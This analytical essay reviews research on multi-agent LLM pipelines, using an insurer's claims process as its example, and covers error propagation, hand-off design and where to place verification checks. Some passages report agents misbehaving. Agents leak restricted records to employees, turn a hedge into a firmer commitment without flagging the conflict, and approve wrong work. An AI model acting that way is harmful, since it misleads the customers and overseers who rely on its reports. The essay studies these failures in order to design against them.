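Part of the improvement probably came from the choice of models rather than the chain. The average scores for the three models match the averages for the three positions to the last decimal place. This implies that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment and that LLaMA-3-70B, which had the lowest hallucination score, always went third. When the researchers tried other orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when it wrote the first answer. That suggests the chain itself accounts for a little over half of the headline improvement.

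The claim-by-claim results are the closest thing here to a measurement of repair and harm:

| What happened to a claim at the next agent | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Still wrong | 21.3% |
| Still wrong, but less so | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Made worse | 7.3% |
| Right, then distorted or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Changed into a different claim | 1.6% |

The 35.2% and 3.8% are not repair and harm rates, respectively, because both are shares of a total that mixes right and wrong claims. Dividing by only the wrong claims would give a repair rate of roughly 37% to 42%, depending on how one treats claims that the agents deleted or changed. The harm rate can't be calculated from the table, which leaves out the right claims that stayed right.

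Jamshidi and colleagues also describe the spread of hallucination with a formula of the same shape as the repair-and-harm formula, in which each score depends on the one before and the scores settle at a fixed level. They attribute part of that level to the question itself, because adding agents cannot remove the uncertainty a vague question leaves. This is plausible, but their chains of two or three agents are too short to show whether the scores level off. Every agent could also see the original question and redo the whole answer, so these chains had more opportunity for repair than a pipeline of narrow agents would.

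### How much should anyone trust "17.2 times"?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of single agents and teams. The 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, task type and team structure, using six sets of tasks and 20 to 100 tasks per combination. It includes models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer among the strongest.

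The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. *Independent* agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them. With *central coordination*, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. *Decentralised* agents debate with one another. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also message one another directly. All five arrangements had the same tools and a similar computing budget.

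The effect of adding agents depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, central coordination raised the success rate from 0.349 to 0.631, an improvement of 80.8%, because one agent could examine company filings while others looked at news and operations. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, independent agents cut the success rate from 0.568 to 0.170, a fall of 70%. Even with central coordination, the rate was half that of a single agent. Making an item in the game takes a few steps that depend on one another. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to checking an inventory that every agent could already see, and their messages used up much of the budget.

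Those percentages are relative to the single agent's success rate. Across all tasks and team structures, the average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3%).

People also often quote the study's figures for error amplification, which are 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times with central coordination. The first figure cannot mean that a team of independent agents fails at 17 times as many tasks as a single agent. The single agent already failed at 53% of tasks, so even a team that failed at everything would have less than twice its failure rate.

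Kim and colleagues define the figure as extra computational work arising from failures of coordination, which they estimate by analysing the tokens (pieces of text) in the agents' logs. They also define a simpler measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The last column of this table applies that definition to the average success rates:

| Arrangement | Success rate | Average turns | "Error amplification" from logs | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
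|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.466 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 0.370 | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Central coordination | 0.463 | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Decentralised | 0.477 | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 0.452 | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The amplification figure does not predict success very well. Decentralised teams had a higher figure than centrally coordinated ones but succeeded slightly more often. In the study's statistical model of performance, amplification was not a significant predictor (p = 0.658). If amplification had no effect, chance alone would produce an association at least this strong about two times in three.

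That does not prove that error propagation is harmless. The researchers calculated one amplification figure for each arrangement and used it for every task, so the model had only five different values. Other features, such as the number of messages and the amount of duplicated work, also differed between arrangements, so their effects are hard to separate from those of amplification. One term that combined amplification with the single agent's success rate reached p = 0.022, but it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing many terms.

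Independent agents whose work nobody compared did clearly worse than a single agent. Central coordination removed nearly all of that disadvantage but did not beat the single agent on average, and it took almost four times as many turns.

Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb that extra agents bring little benefit once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The evidence for it is mixed. The term in their model that directly represents this effect weakens under stricter statistical tests. The result they call most robust concerns a different term, and mainly shows that all arrangements do better on tasks that are easier for a single agent. However, the rule was correct in 15 of 16 further comparisons. In a test of three newer models on web research, the best team scored only 3 percentage points higher than a single agent when the single agent scored 45%, but 14 points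 higher when it scored 34% or 36%.

The full equation correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held out from fitting. But for the three newer models, it always predicted the hybrid team, which was never the best. A designer would do better to test the options than to rely on the equation.

### When one agent is the better choice

The case for a single agent is strongest when each step depends on the previous one and all the material fits into one context. Dividing such work adds hand-offs without letting agents work in parallel. Much of the claims pipeline fits this description. The assessor agent cannot set an amount until the policy's coverage is established, and the writer agent cannot draft the letter until the amount is set. None of the teams in the study by Kim and colleagues was a fixed chain of narrow agents, so their planning results are only a rough guide,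 but they do put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the longer chain.

Using several agents makes more sense when parts of the job can run in parallel, as in the financial analysis, or when the full file is long enough to cause the kind of errors Zhao found. Cost can also justify dividing the work, as can a rule that keeps medical records away from the agent that writes letters. Voting among agents is another possible reason, although it helps less when they tend to miss the same things. If the only problem is missing facts, better source material may be cheaper. In tests by Jamshidi and colleagues, a single agent with retrieved documents had higher factual accuracy than the three-agent chain, but also a higher hallucination score.

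The insurer can settle the question by running the same old claims through the current five-agent pipeline and through a single agent that reads the customer's documents and the policy, sets the amount and writes the letter. If the pipeline gets 85% of claims right, the single agent has to beat that figure without making costlier mistakes.

The insurer could then decide whether to add a separate reviewer. Suppose the single agent gets 90% of claims right. A reviewer that sees only the finished file and repairs 20% of errors improves the result only if it spoils fewer than about 2% of the correct claims. A reviewer that also sees the photograph of the quote might repair 60% of errors, and would still help if it spoiled up to 6% of the correct claims.

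## Writing instructions and hand-offs that keep the original intent

If the insurer keeps its chain of agents, it has to decide what each one passes to the next, so that the task does not change along the way.

### How an instruction loses its meaning

Suppose the insurer adds an orchestrator for water damage claims, which vary too much for a fixed sequence. The head of claims tells it to "pay if the water damage is covered". She knows the policies cover a burst pipe but not a shower that has leaked for months, so someone has to find out what caused the damage. She leaves that out because any claims handler would know it.

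A customer then claims $9,000 for a rotten bathroom floor. The orchestrator paraphrases the instruction as "check whether the policy covers water damage", which turns a question about this floor into one about the policy in general. It sends this to the policy agent with a record that gives no cause. The policy agent finds a clause on "sudden escape of water", assumes that a pipe burst, as in most such claims, and writes "Covered: sudden escape of water". The assessor agent treats "sudden" as an established fact and approves $8,500. The shower had actually leaked since spring, but no person reviews the payment because it is below $10,000.

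Every agent here followed its instructions, so this was not a case of disobeying the task specification, which is one of MAST's system-design failures. The head of claims left a gap in the specification, and the policy agent filled it with a reasonable guess. The main problem was the next hand-off, which gave the assessor agent no way to tell the guess from a finding.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, studied a similar change in a simulated sales office, where six agents handled a customer's request for an 18% discount. A finance manager had said in a meeting that he was personally inclined to agree, but the pricing committee, which had the authority to decide, had not seen the request. Only the first agent read the meeting transcript, while the others worked from summaries, a customer database, a forecast and a draft email.

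Across 150 runs with ten models, the first summary dropped the manager's hedge in 137 of the 146 cases that the researchers could score. Almost every hand-off kept the scope of the offer intact. The status of the decision most often first went wrong in the customer database, where none of the four status options meant "one manager likes the idea". When the database and the summary differed, the agent that merged them chose the version that implied a firmer commitment in 41 of 50 cases and never flagged the conflict. In 38 runs, the customer received an email that misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. Agents stopped the error in another 60 runs, mostly when a sales agent was deciding whether to send the email.

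### Agents that carry out whatever they receive

A person in the policy agent's position might have asked what caused the damage. Tomašev and colleagues explain why an agent might not. In the study of organisations, people who accept someone's authority have a *zone of indifference*, a range of instructions that they carry out without much thought. For a current AI agent, this zone includes almost any request that breaks no explicit rule and triggers no safety filter. A small misunderstanding can therefore pass through many agents in a long chain, because each request looks acceptable on its own.

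The paper also borrows the idea of an *authority gradient* from aviation. A senior person may overestimate what a junior one knows and give too little detail, while the junior one hesitates to object. Models trained to follow instructions and please users may hesitate similarly. As a remedy, the paper proposes "dynamic cognitive friction", meaning that an agent should notice when a permitted request is too ambiguous in context and either challenge it or ask a person. For steps that are hard to undo, such as a payment, the paper also calls for "liability firebreaks", where someone must accept responsibility before the work continues.

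This is a proposal rather than a finding, but another experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that agents rarely supply this friction themselves. An employee's assistant agent passed an ordinary planning question to a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security. The specialist could open records that the employee was not allowed to see, and it had a tool for asking the assistant questions. Specialists used the tool in only six of 90 runs, always after opening the private record. They never asked who wanted the information or what that person was allowed to see. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of the 90 runs.

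The researchers had made leaks likely by telling the specialist to trust the assistant and give complete answers, so the rate of 70 in 90 doesn't predict how often leaks would occur in ordinary offices. It does show that giving an agent a way to ask questions is not enough if nothing prompts the agent to use it.

The fix required four fields in each request: who wanted the information, which record it concerned, which parts that person could see, and the question itself. A program took the first three from the company's systems and rejected any request without them. The specialist was also instructed to share only the permitted parts. Nothing leaked in 20 new runs, but the retest used one model that was not among the original ten, and with so few runs the true leak rate could still be as high as 16%.

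### What repeated rewriting does to a message

Several experiments resemble the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message along a line. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news story was originally about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off his vehicle. The final version was about a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation after a rock caused an explosion.

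Chains lost facts slowly when they went through French and much faster when they went through Thai. When chains mixed languages and models, only 5–8% of the statements in a text still matched the original after ten rounds. Rephrasing within English also lost facts. Stricter prompts reduced the loss, as did a low "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) sent 20 texts through chains of 50 steps, using six models and telling each agent to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Over many steps, properties such as length and tone drifted towards values typical of the model, whatever the starting text. This drift was strongest for "continue", the loosest instruction, and weakest for "rephrase". Vague instructions therefore seem to give the model's own habits more influence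 over the result.

Fifty or a hundred rewrites by small, old models are a harsh test, and capable models do far better when they only have to pass a message on. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) sent twelve-fact briefs through six agents in five formats. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, at least 97% of the facts survived in every format. Ordinary prose did as well as JSON, a data format with named fields, if agents were told to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. With a much smaller model, only 61–82% of the facts survived.

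Accurate copying also preserves mistakes, as it did with the $1,800 in the storm claim. When Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one halfway along the small model's chains, the wrong name was still there at the end in 83–100% of them, depending on the format.

Most pipelines transform information as well as copy it. Zeng cites a study by Ao and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and attributes the contrast to the difference between copying and transforming. Laban, Schnabel and Neville tested transformation with pairs of edits in which the second should undo the first (*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, 2026). For example, a model split an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, then merged them. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Newer models have since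 replaced all three, so the figure may now be too high.

Short tests can also mislead. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT 5 scored 48% and Kimi K2.5 scored 64%. An insurer that tests a single hand-off may learn little about how a model will do over a long chain.

### Summaries of summaries

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a three-agent chain that consistently changed the meaning of technical product reports when turning them into advertisements. It suggests that the later agents went wrong because they could not see the original report. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested a closely related explanation using 56 small text games with hidden rules.

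A single agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. In another arrangement, eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters. The game's designer could state all the rules in that space, and agents that received the designer's note nearly always won. Even so, after eight agents the chain usually played about as well as the single agent had after four games or fewer.

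Liu then changed one thing at a time. A new agent with the full record of earlier games did about as well as the agent that had played them all, so changing agents did no harm in itself. In another version, the writer of each note could read the full record, but the next player still received only 300 characters. In the games with the largest losses, this recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% for a weaker model. Most of the loss for the two stronger models therefore came from writing each note from the previous one. Telling the writer to record its evidence, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, helped little.

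The contents of the notes fit this explanation. A correct fact in one note was still correct in the next almost nine times in ten. But a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only about one time in seven, and agents corrected a wrong fact at most a fifth of the time.

The insurer should therefore let each agent write its hand-off from the customer's documents as well as the previous agent's summary, though this gives up some of the benefit of a narrow context. A compromise is to pass on a short summary with links to the documents, and to require each agent to open the source for any fact that decides the payment. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026), which measured accuracy losses of up to 40 percentage points at hand-offs, also concludes that the choice of what to keep in a hand-off matters more than the amount kept.

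Liu's games are artificial. The loss also almost disappeared in games that GPT-6.1 Sol could work out within two attempts. The result therefore probably matters less for a simple storm claim than for a claim where evidence builds up slowly, such as a suspected fraud or a dispute with months of letters.

### Whether structured hand-offs help

A builder can also give hand-offs a fixed structure. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested this with a planner that proposed an answer, an executor that worked on it and a critic that reviewed it. The study used eight configurations of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the simple version, each agent only passed on its output. In the structured version, the pipeline validated each output, put it in a consistent format and kept a record for assigning blame.

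| Test | Change in accuracy with structure, in percentage points | Best structured pipeline | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval (exam questions) | −2.3 to +19.8 | 93.5% | 92.4% |
| PythonIO (programming) | −0.8 to +36.2 | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| LogiQA (logic) | −0.1 to +3.8 | 85.2% | 84.5% |

The largest gain came from a pipeline of three Claude agents, which rose from 61% to 98% on the programming questions, but that was not typical. Scores rose by more than 15 points in six of the 24 comparisons. In half, they changed by less than two points in either direction, and in five they fell. The best pipelines beat Gemini alone by at most three questions on any test, while structured pipelines cost roughly two to three times as much as a single model.

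The hand-offs may not explain the large gains. Claude got 46% of the programming questions wrong when working alone and 4% wrong as the planner in the structured pipelines. The planner comes first and receives no hand-off, so something else about the structured version, perhaps the wording of its prompts, must have helped. The tests were also multiple choice, so the answer that agents passed along was a single letter, with no units, scope or hedge to lose.

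Adding structure did not clearly help in the simulated sales office either. When Ma and colleagues added approval fields to the customer database, agents sent the customer a false status in 12 of 30 runs, compared with 9 of 30 without the extra fields. Chance could explain that difference, but the researchers suspect agents treated a completed field as proof of a completed review. The permission fields in their other experiment may have worked better because a program filled them from a reliable source, whereas the sales office agents filled in the fields themselves and could enter a guess.

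### Hospital handovers and a lost spacecraft

The best evidence for structured hand-offs comes from studies of people. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Starmer, Spector and colleagues studied nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada, where doctors hand over their patients at each change of shift. The hospitals introduced a format called I-PASS: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with plans for what might go wrong, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

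Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. The fall was significant at six of the nine hospitals. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30%. Harm that better care could not have prevented hardly changed, so a general improvement in patients' health is an unlikely explanation. Spoken handovers took about as long as before. But the study compared hospitals before and after the change without randomising them, and the programme also included training, observation and a publicity campaign, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the format alone.

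Synthesis by the receiver would be easy to copy in an agent pipeline. If the policy agent had to restate its task before starting, it might write "confirm cover for a burst pipe", and the orchestrator or a program could then check the claim and find that nobody had mentioned a burst pipe.

NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after nobody enforced a clear specification. Software from the spacecraft's builder, Lockheed Martin, reported the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds. Navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory read the figures as newton-seconds and so underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.45. NASA's investigation board estimated that the spacecraft came within about 57 km of Mars instead of the planned 226 km, which was too low to survive.

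The data specification required metric units, but testing did not catch the file that violated it. The navigators noticed that some figures did not fit, but the teams handled this by email instead of using the formal process for reporting problems. An insurer should therefore attach the unit to each number, have a program check it, and send doubts to someone who is required to answer them.

### Rewriting "pay if the water damage is covered"

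A good hand-off covers seven things: the purpose of the work, its scope, the units, the sources, an acceptance test that the result must pass, the confidence behind each fact, and when to stop and ask. No experiment appears to have tested this whole list, but each item addresses a failure described above. The head of claims could rewrite her instruction like this:

| Part | New instruction |
|---|---|
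| Purpose | Pay promptly for water damage that the customer's policy covers, and do not pay for damage that it excludes. |
| Scope | Decide whether the policy covers this damage, given its cause and when it began. Do not decide whether the repair price is fair. |
| Units | Give costs in dollars, including tax, before subtracting the customer's $500. Give the date the damage began and the date the customer found it. |
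| Sources | Use the customer's documents and the policy in force on the date the damage began. Link each fact to the page it comes from. |
| Acceptance test | The decision names a cause, quotes the policy clause that applies and links to evidence for both. |
| Confidence | Mark each fact "stated in a document", "inferred" or "unknown", and keep the mark when passing the fact on. |
| Stop and ask | If the cause or start date is inferred or unknown, ask the customer. If documents conflict or the policy seems to exclude the damage, ask a claims handler. |

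With this instruction, the policy agent could still suspect a burst pipe, but it would have to label the cause as inferred and ask the customer. A program could hold the payment until the label changed. Labels are probably safer than percentages here, because models are often overconfident and "90% sure" does not specify what the next agent should do. An agent can still apply the wrong label, so the link to the source matters too.

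### The cost of asking too often

Asking makes sense when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the cost of the error, exceeds the cost of the question. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 water claims a month and 300 do not state a cause. If each question takes ten minutes of staff time, or $10, asking about all 300 costs $3,000. If guesses would be wrong in 10% of those cases, at an average cost of $4,000 per error, guessing would cost $120,000. At these costs, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 0.25%.

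But if agents applied that rule to every detail, staff would have too many questions to answer. Answering five questions per claim would take more than 800 hours a month, the work of about five full-time employees. Customers would also wait longer, and tired staff might start to approve whatever the agent suggested. Agents should therefore check the file first and ask only about gaps that could change the decision or the amount.

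The insurer should also count how often agents ask customers each question. If agents ask 300 customers a month what caused the damage, the insurer should add that question to the claim form.

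## Deciding where to put automatic checks

Even well-written hand-offs will carry some wrong figures, so the insurer also needs automatic checks, run by a program or another agent, to stop them. It could put a check after every agent, or only one just before payment. Recent experiments on agent pipelines seem to favour checking after every agent, while an old principle of network design favours a single check at the end.

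### How an error becomes harder to find

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tracked planted errors through a pipeline that writes financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst agent calculated changes and ratios from them, a writer agent turned the results into prose, and a reviewer agent checked that the report was consistent. Only the researcher could read the filings. The pipeline answered 140 questions. For each one, a program altered two or three figures in the researcher's output before the analyst received it, for a total of 346 errors. The program changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40%, and percentages by 3–12 percentage points.

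Two checkers then looked for the errors in the output of every stage. One was GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the correct figures. The other was a program that compared each number with reference data.

| Output of | Errors found by the model judge | Errors found by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

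The paper's example shows why detection falls. Boeing's cost of goods sold is given as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. At first, anyone with the filing can compare the two numbers. The analyst then calculates an 8.3% rise, a figure that appears in no filing, so a checker would have to work backwards to find the error. The writer turns the rise into a sentence about cost pressures and supply chains, and the reviewer approves a coherent story. Detection falls mostly at the first two hand-offs, where the figure changes form. It hardly changes at the reviewer stage, where the text stays nearly the same. In the final reports, 82 of the 346 errors escaped both checkers.

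The $1,300 offer in the storm claim arose in a similar way. The assessor agent subtracted $500 from a misread figure, so the offer matches no number on the builder's quote.

In a further experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same kind of program in different places:

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
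| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The check placed after the researcher agent found 75.4% of the errors on its own, and the two later checks raised the total only to 76.9%. Quality fell mainly because, in about a third of the cases the checks caught, the next agent removed the wrong figure without adding the right one. The quality score also measured only consistency, so a fluent report built on a false number could score well.

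### Whether timing matters more than method

Singh and Pawar conclude that when a pipeline checks its work matters more than whether it checks at all, but their design exaggerates the difference. The end check could detect an error but could not send the report back, so the 2.3-point improvement over no check is probably variation between runs. In the first experiment, the program still found 67.1% of the errors in the final text. An end check that could return reports for correction might have removed many of them.

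The design also favoured the first check, because every error was already there when it ran. If the analyst had made a mistake in its own calculation, a check on the researcher's figures could not have found it. The last check found only 10.7% of the planted errors, but after the earlier checks only 24.6% were still present in the writer's text, so it may have caught over 40% of those.

The program's reference data included the correct answers, which a live pipeline rarely has. The insurer has the customer's photograph, but a person or model has to read it and could misread it again.

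Detection fell from the first stage to the last by 21 points for the model judge and 25 for the program, which is a fairer measure of the effect of timing. The choice of checker mattered at least as much as timing. When Singh and Pawar tried several models on the researcher's output, detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5. Models found wrong percentages more easily than wrong dollar amounts, which often looked plausible, as the $1,800 roof repair did.

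The study's mathematical model is also flawed. It multiplies the three checks' miss rates (24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%) to predict that 10.6% of errors will survive, but 16.2% did. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to number formats and rounding. But the product predicts how many errors all three checks will miss, and they missed 23.1%. Some of those errors disappeared when later agents left out the figures containing them. Multiplication works only if the checks miss errors independently, and here the later checks missed 94% of the errors that the first one had missed.

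In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the checking method alone. They put a check after every subtask and compared two kinds. In one version, a general checker judged each result against the subtask's instructions. In the other, the planner wrote specific tests for each subtask in advance, often as short programs.

On a set of hard programming tasks, accuracy with the general checker was 28.4%, the same as with no checks. The checker approved a wrong program in every task the team failed, or 71.6% of all tasks. The specific tests raised accuracy to 40.5% and cut wrong approvals to 23.0% of tasks, but they also rejected correct work in 21.6%. Writing the tests also changed the planner's plans, so the tests themselves may not account for the whole gain. A single agent running on the planner's model scored 36.5%.

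Checks at the end can also work well. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking coding agents, using seven models. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, reminders to check during the work raised average accuracy by 3.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and making the agent check its own work before finishing raised it by 0.7 to 6.0 points. A separate critic at the end raised it by 5.9 to 9.5 points, at 1.13 to 1.25 times the original cost.

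That critic could read the original task, run the finished work and return its findings to the agent. The end check in the snowball study could do none of these. But each coding agent worked alone and its files stayed available, so less information was lost than in a chain of summaries. Timing matters in a chain, but the evidence does not show that timing matters more than what a check can read and what it can do about an error.

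### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark made the case for a final check in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984). Their example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disk could misread the file, the software could copy it wrongly, the network could lose part of it, or either computer could crash. Engineers could reinforce each step, but even a perfect network would remove only one of these threats. The program would still need to compare the finished copy with the original and try again if they differed. Once it does that, earlier checks are useful only for improving performance.

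Saltzer and colleagues describe a network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that checked data on every hop between its gateway computers, so programmers assumed that transfers were reliable. One faulty gateway occasionally swapped two bytes while the data sat in its memory, where no check applied. The errors damaged parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files by hand with old printouts.

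Checks at each hand-off in the claims pipeline could leave similar gaps. Even a perfect check on the reader agent's record would not show that the policy agent later applied the wrong clause. Only a check that covers the whole route, from the customer's documents to the payment, could catch every kind of error.

The end-to-end argument depends on identifying the right ends. The reviewer agent compares the letter with the file, but the pipeline produced both. A real end-to-end check would compare the proposed payment with the customer's documents and the policy.

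This is consistent with the snowball study because copying a file differs from handling a claim. A program can check a copied file almost perfectly by comparing it with the original. The final check on a claim has to compare a decision letter with a photograph of a quote, which means redoing some of the work, and it will make mistakes. Checking the reader agent's record straight away is easier because the amount should still match the photograph. Links from each fact to its source would also make the final check easier.

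Early checks also reduce repeated work, which is the performance benefit Saltzer and colleagues had in mind. Suppose each stage is right 95% of the time, and a perfect end check sends every failure back to the start. A five-stage chain would need 1.3 runs per claim on average, a 20-stage chain 2.8 and a 50-stage chain 13. The real numbers could be higher, since agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same cases. An end check alone is impractical for very long tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a method that splits the work into the smallest possible steps and corrects errors at each one.

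For the claims pipeline, rerunning four agents costs little, so the main reason to check early is that the error is easier to find.

### What extra checks cost

Each check costs money and stops some correct work as well as errors, so the insurer has to choose where to put them. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models organisations whose members sometimes approve bad projects and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, while in a polyarchy, approval from any one member is enough.

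The original model has only two decision-makers, as Kretschmer and Jaspersen (2020) point out in *The Efficiency of Mediocrity*, but the same calculation works for three. Suppose each screen passes 95% of good cases and 20% of bad ones, and the screens err independently. Three screens in a row pass 0.95³, or 86%, of good cases and 0.2³, or 0.8%, of bad ones. If one approval were enough, nearly all good cases would pass, but so would 49% of bad ones.

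Adding the screens one at a time shows how quickly the benefit falls. Take 100 claims, of which 85 are right and 15 wrong:

| Screen | Wrong claims it stops | Right claims it stops |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 4.3 |
| Second | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Third | 0.5 | 3.8 |

The first screen stops nearly three wrong claims for every right one. The third stops eight right claims for every wrong one, and it would do worse if the screens tended to miss the same errors. Sah and Stiglitz's later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), works out the best number of screens when each evaluation has a cost.

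A pipeline doesn't have to require unanimous approval. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026), had six checkers vote on each answer and generated a new one unless at least four approved. They tested this on a maths problem that GPT-4o-mini got wrong 62% of the time after a user insisted on a false answer. Of the answers that passed the vote, 15.6% were wrong, and the process cost 6.6 times as much as a single unchecked answer. If a pipeline requires unanimity and counts a checker's technical failure as a rejection, one such failure is enough to reject a correct answer. *Viva La Vida* (2026) identifies this combination as the cause of failed verification in a system that searches for mathematical proofs.

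False alarms do more damage when an agent responds by rewriting correct work. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones and did not significantly improve accuracy. A reviewer from another model family raised accuracy by 12 percentage points without making any correct answers wrong. The weakest reviewer doubled the number of tokens used but changed none of the 100 final answers.

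Agents do not always fix the errors they find. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten coding agents that checked their own work. When a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time, but the agents fixed only about half of the errors they found.

Running an automatic check may be the smallest part of its total cost. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) added a final check to simulated customer-service work in a shop. It rejected 61% of wrong outcomes and 17% of right ones, and cost less than a cent per case. More elaborate arrangements cost much more to run. In the study by Kim and colleagues, teams that cross-checked their work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, but needed several times as many turns.

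### A rule for placing checks

A check is worth adding if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of running it and dealing with its alarms:

e × c × H > k + a × A

Here e is the share of claims that are wrong when they reach the check, c is the share of those wrong claims that the check finds and someone then corrects, and H is the average harm from a wrong claim. On the cost side, k is the cost of checking one claim, a is the share of all claims that the check stops, rightly or wrongly, and A is the cost of dealing with one stopped claim, including any delay to the customer.

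*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) derives a similar condition from a theoretical model. A better check is worthwhile if its extra cost is no more than the product of four quantities: the harm from an error, the chance that the incoming work is wrong, the improvement in the catch rate, and the chance that the next agent does not spoil the work anyway. The last factor matters because catching an old error achieves nothing if a new one replaces it. Neither this condition nor the formula that Zhang, Xu and Chen use to value a check has a term for false alarms; the latter counts a correct result as a success even if the check holds it back. For an insurer, leaving out false alarms would omit a large part of the cost.

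H should include only harm that no other check would prevent, and it should count the customer's losses as well as the insurer's. An insurer that counted only its own losses would treat every underpayment as a saving and have no reason to look for the error in the storm claim.

The insurer can choose checks one at a time, each time recalculating which one gives the most benefit per dollar. *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (2026) proves that, in its model of strong agents correcting weak ones, this method achieves at least 63% of the error reduction of the best possible placement on the same budget.

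Regardless of the formula's result, the pipeline should check the work before any action that is hard to undo, because no later check can help and estimates of rare, serious harm are unreliable. In the shop experiment, the final check ran after the agent had finished, so it could reject an outcome but left the refunds and cancellations behind it in place.

The pipeline must also hold the action until the check is finished. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *COCO*, describe a system that monitors selected high-risk stages while later agents continue working, and returns to the faulty stage if it finds an error. Average scores were 0.6% to 9.5% higher than in the same workflows without monitoring, and in one setup the monitoring added no delay. This approach would suit drafting a letter, which an agent can rewrite, but a payment might already have gone through by the time the monitor found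 an error.

If a check crashes before an irreversible action, the system should treat the crash as a refusal. It also needs a way to handle refused work. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) separates the decision to accept a result from the route for repairing it, and adds a safe stop for when no permitted repair remains. *VReAct* (2026) limits how many times a check can reject the same work. Once the limit is reached, the system gives no answer and reports which level failed, so an agent cannot keep retrying until a faulty result passes.

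Fixed rules can work well at these points. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), programs blocked actions that broke company policy. On the 18 tasks where at least one rule came into play, success rose from 33.3% to 66.7%. Results got worse on three of those tasks, so the insurer would need to test its rules for false alarms too.

A check on proposed actions cannot detect a required action that was never proposed. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) found that the most common error for every agent tested was leaving out a required change. The insurer therefore also needs a program that compares the claims received with the decisions made and flags any claim that has no decision.

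### Checks for the claims pipeline

Suppose the insurer handles 1,000 home claims a month and, after running old claims through the pipeline, expects these errors. The figures are invented and don't account for the handler who signs off large payments. Harm means money that the customer or the insurer wrongly loses.

| Source of the error | Wrong claims a month | Average harm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
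| Reader agent misreads the quote | 30 | $2,000 | $60,000 |
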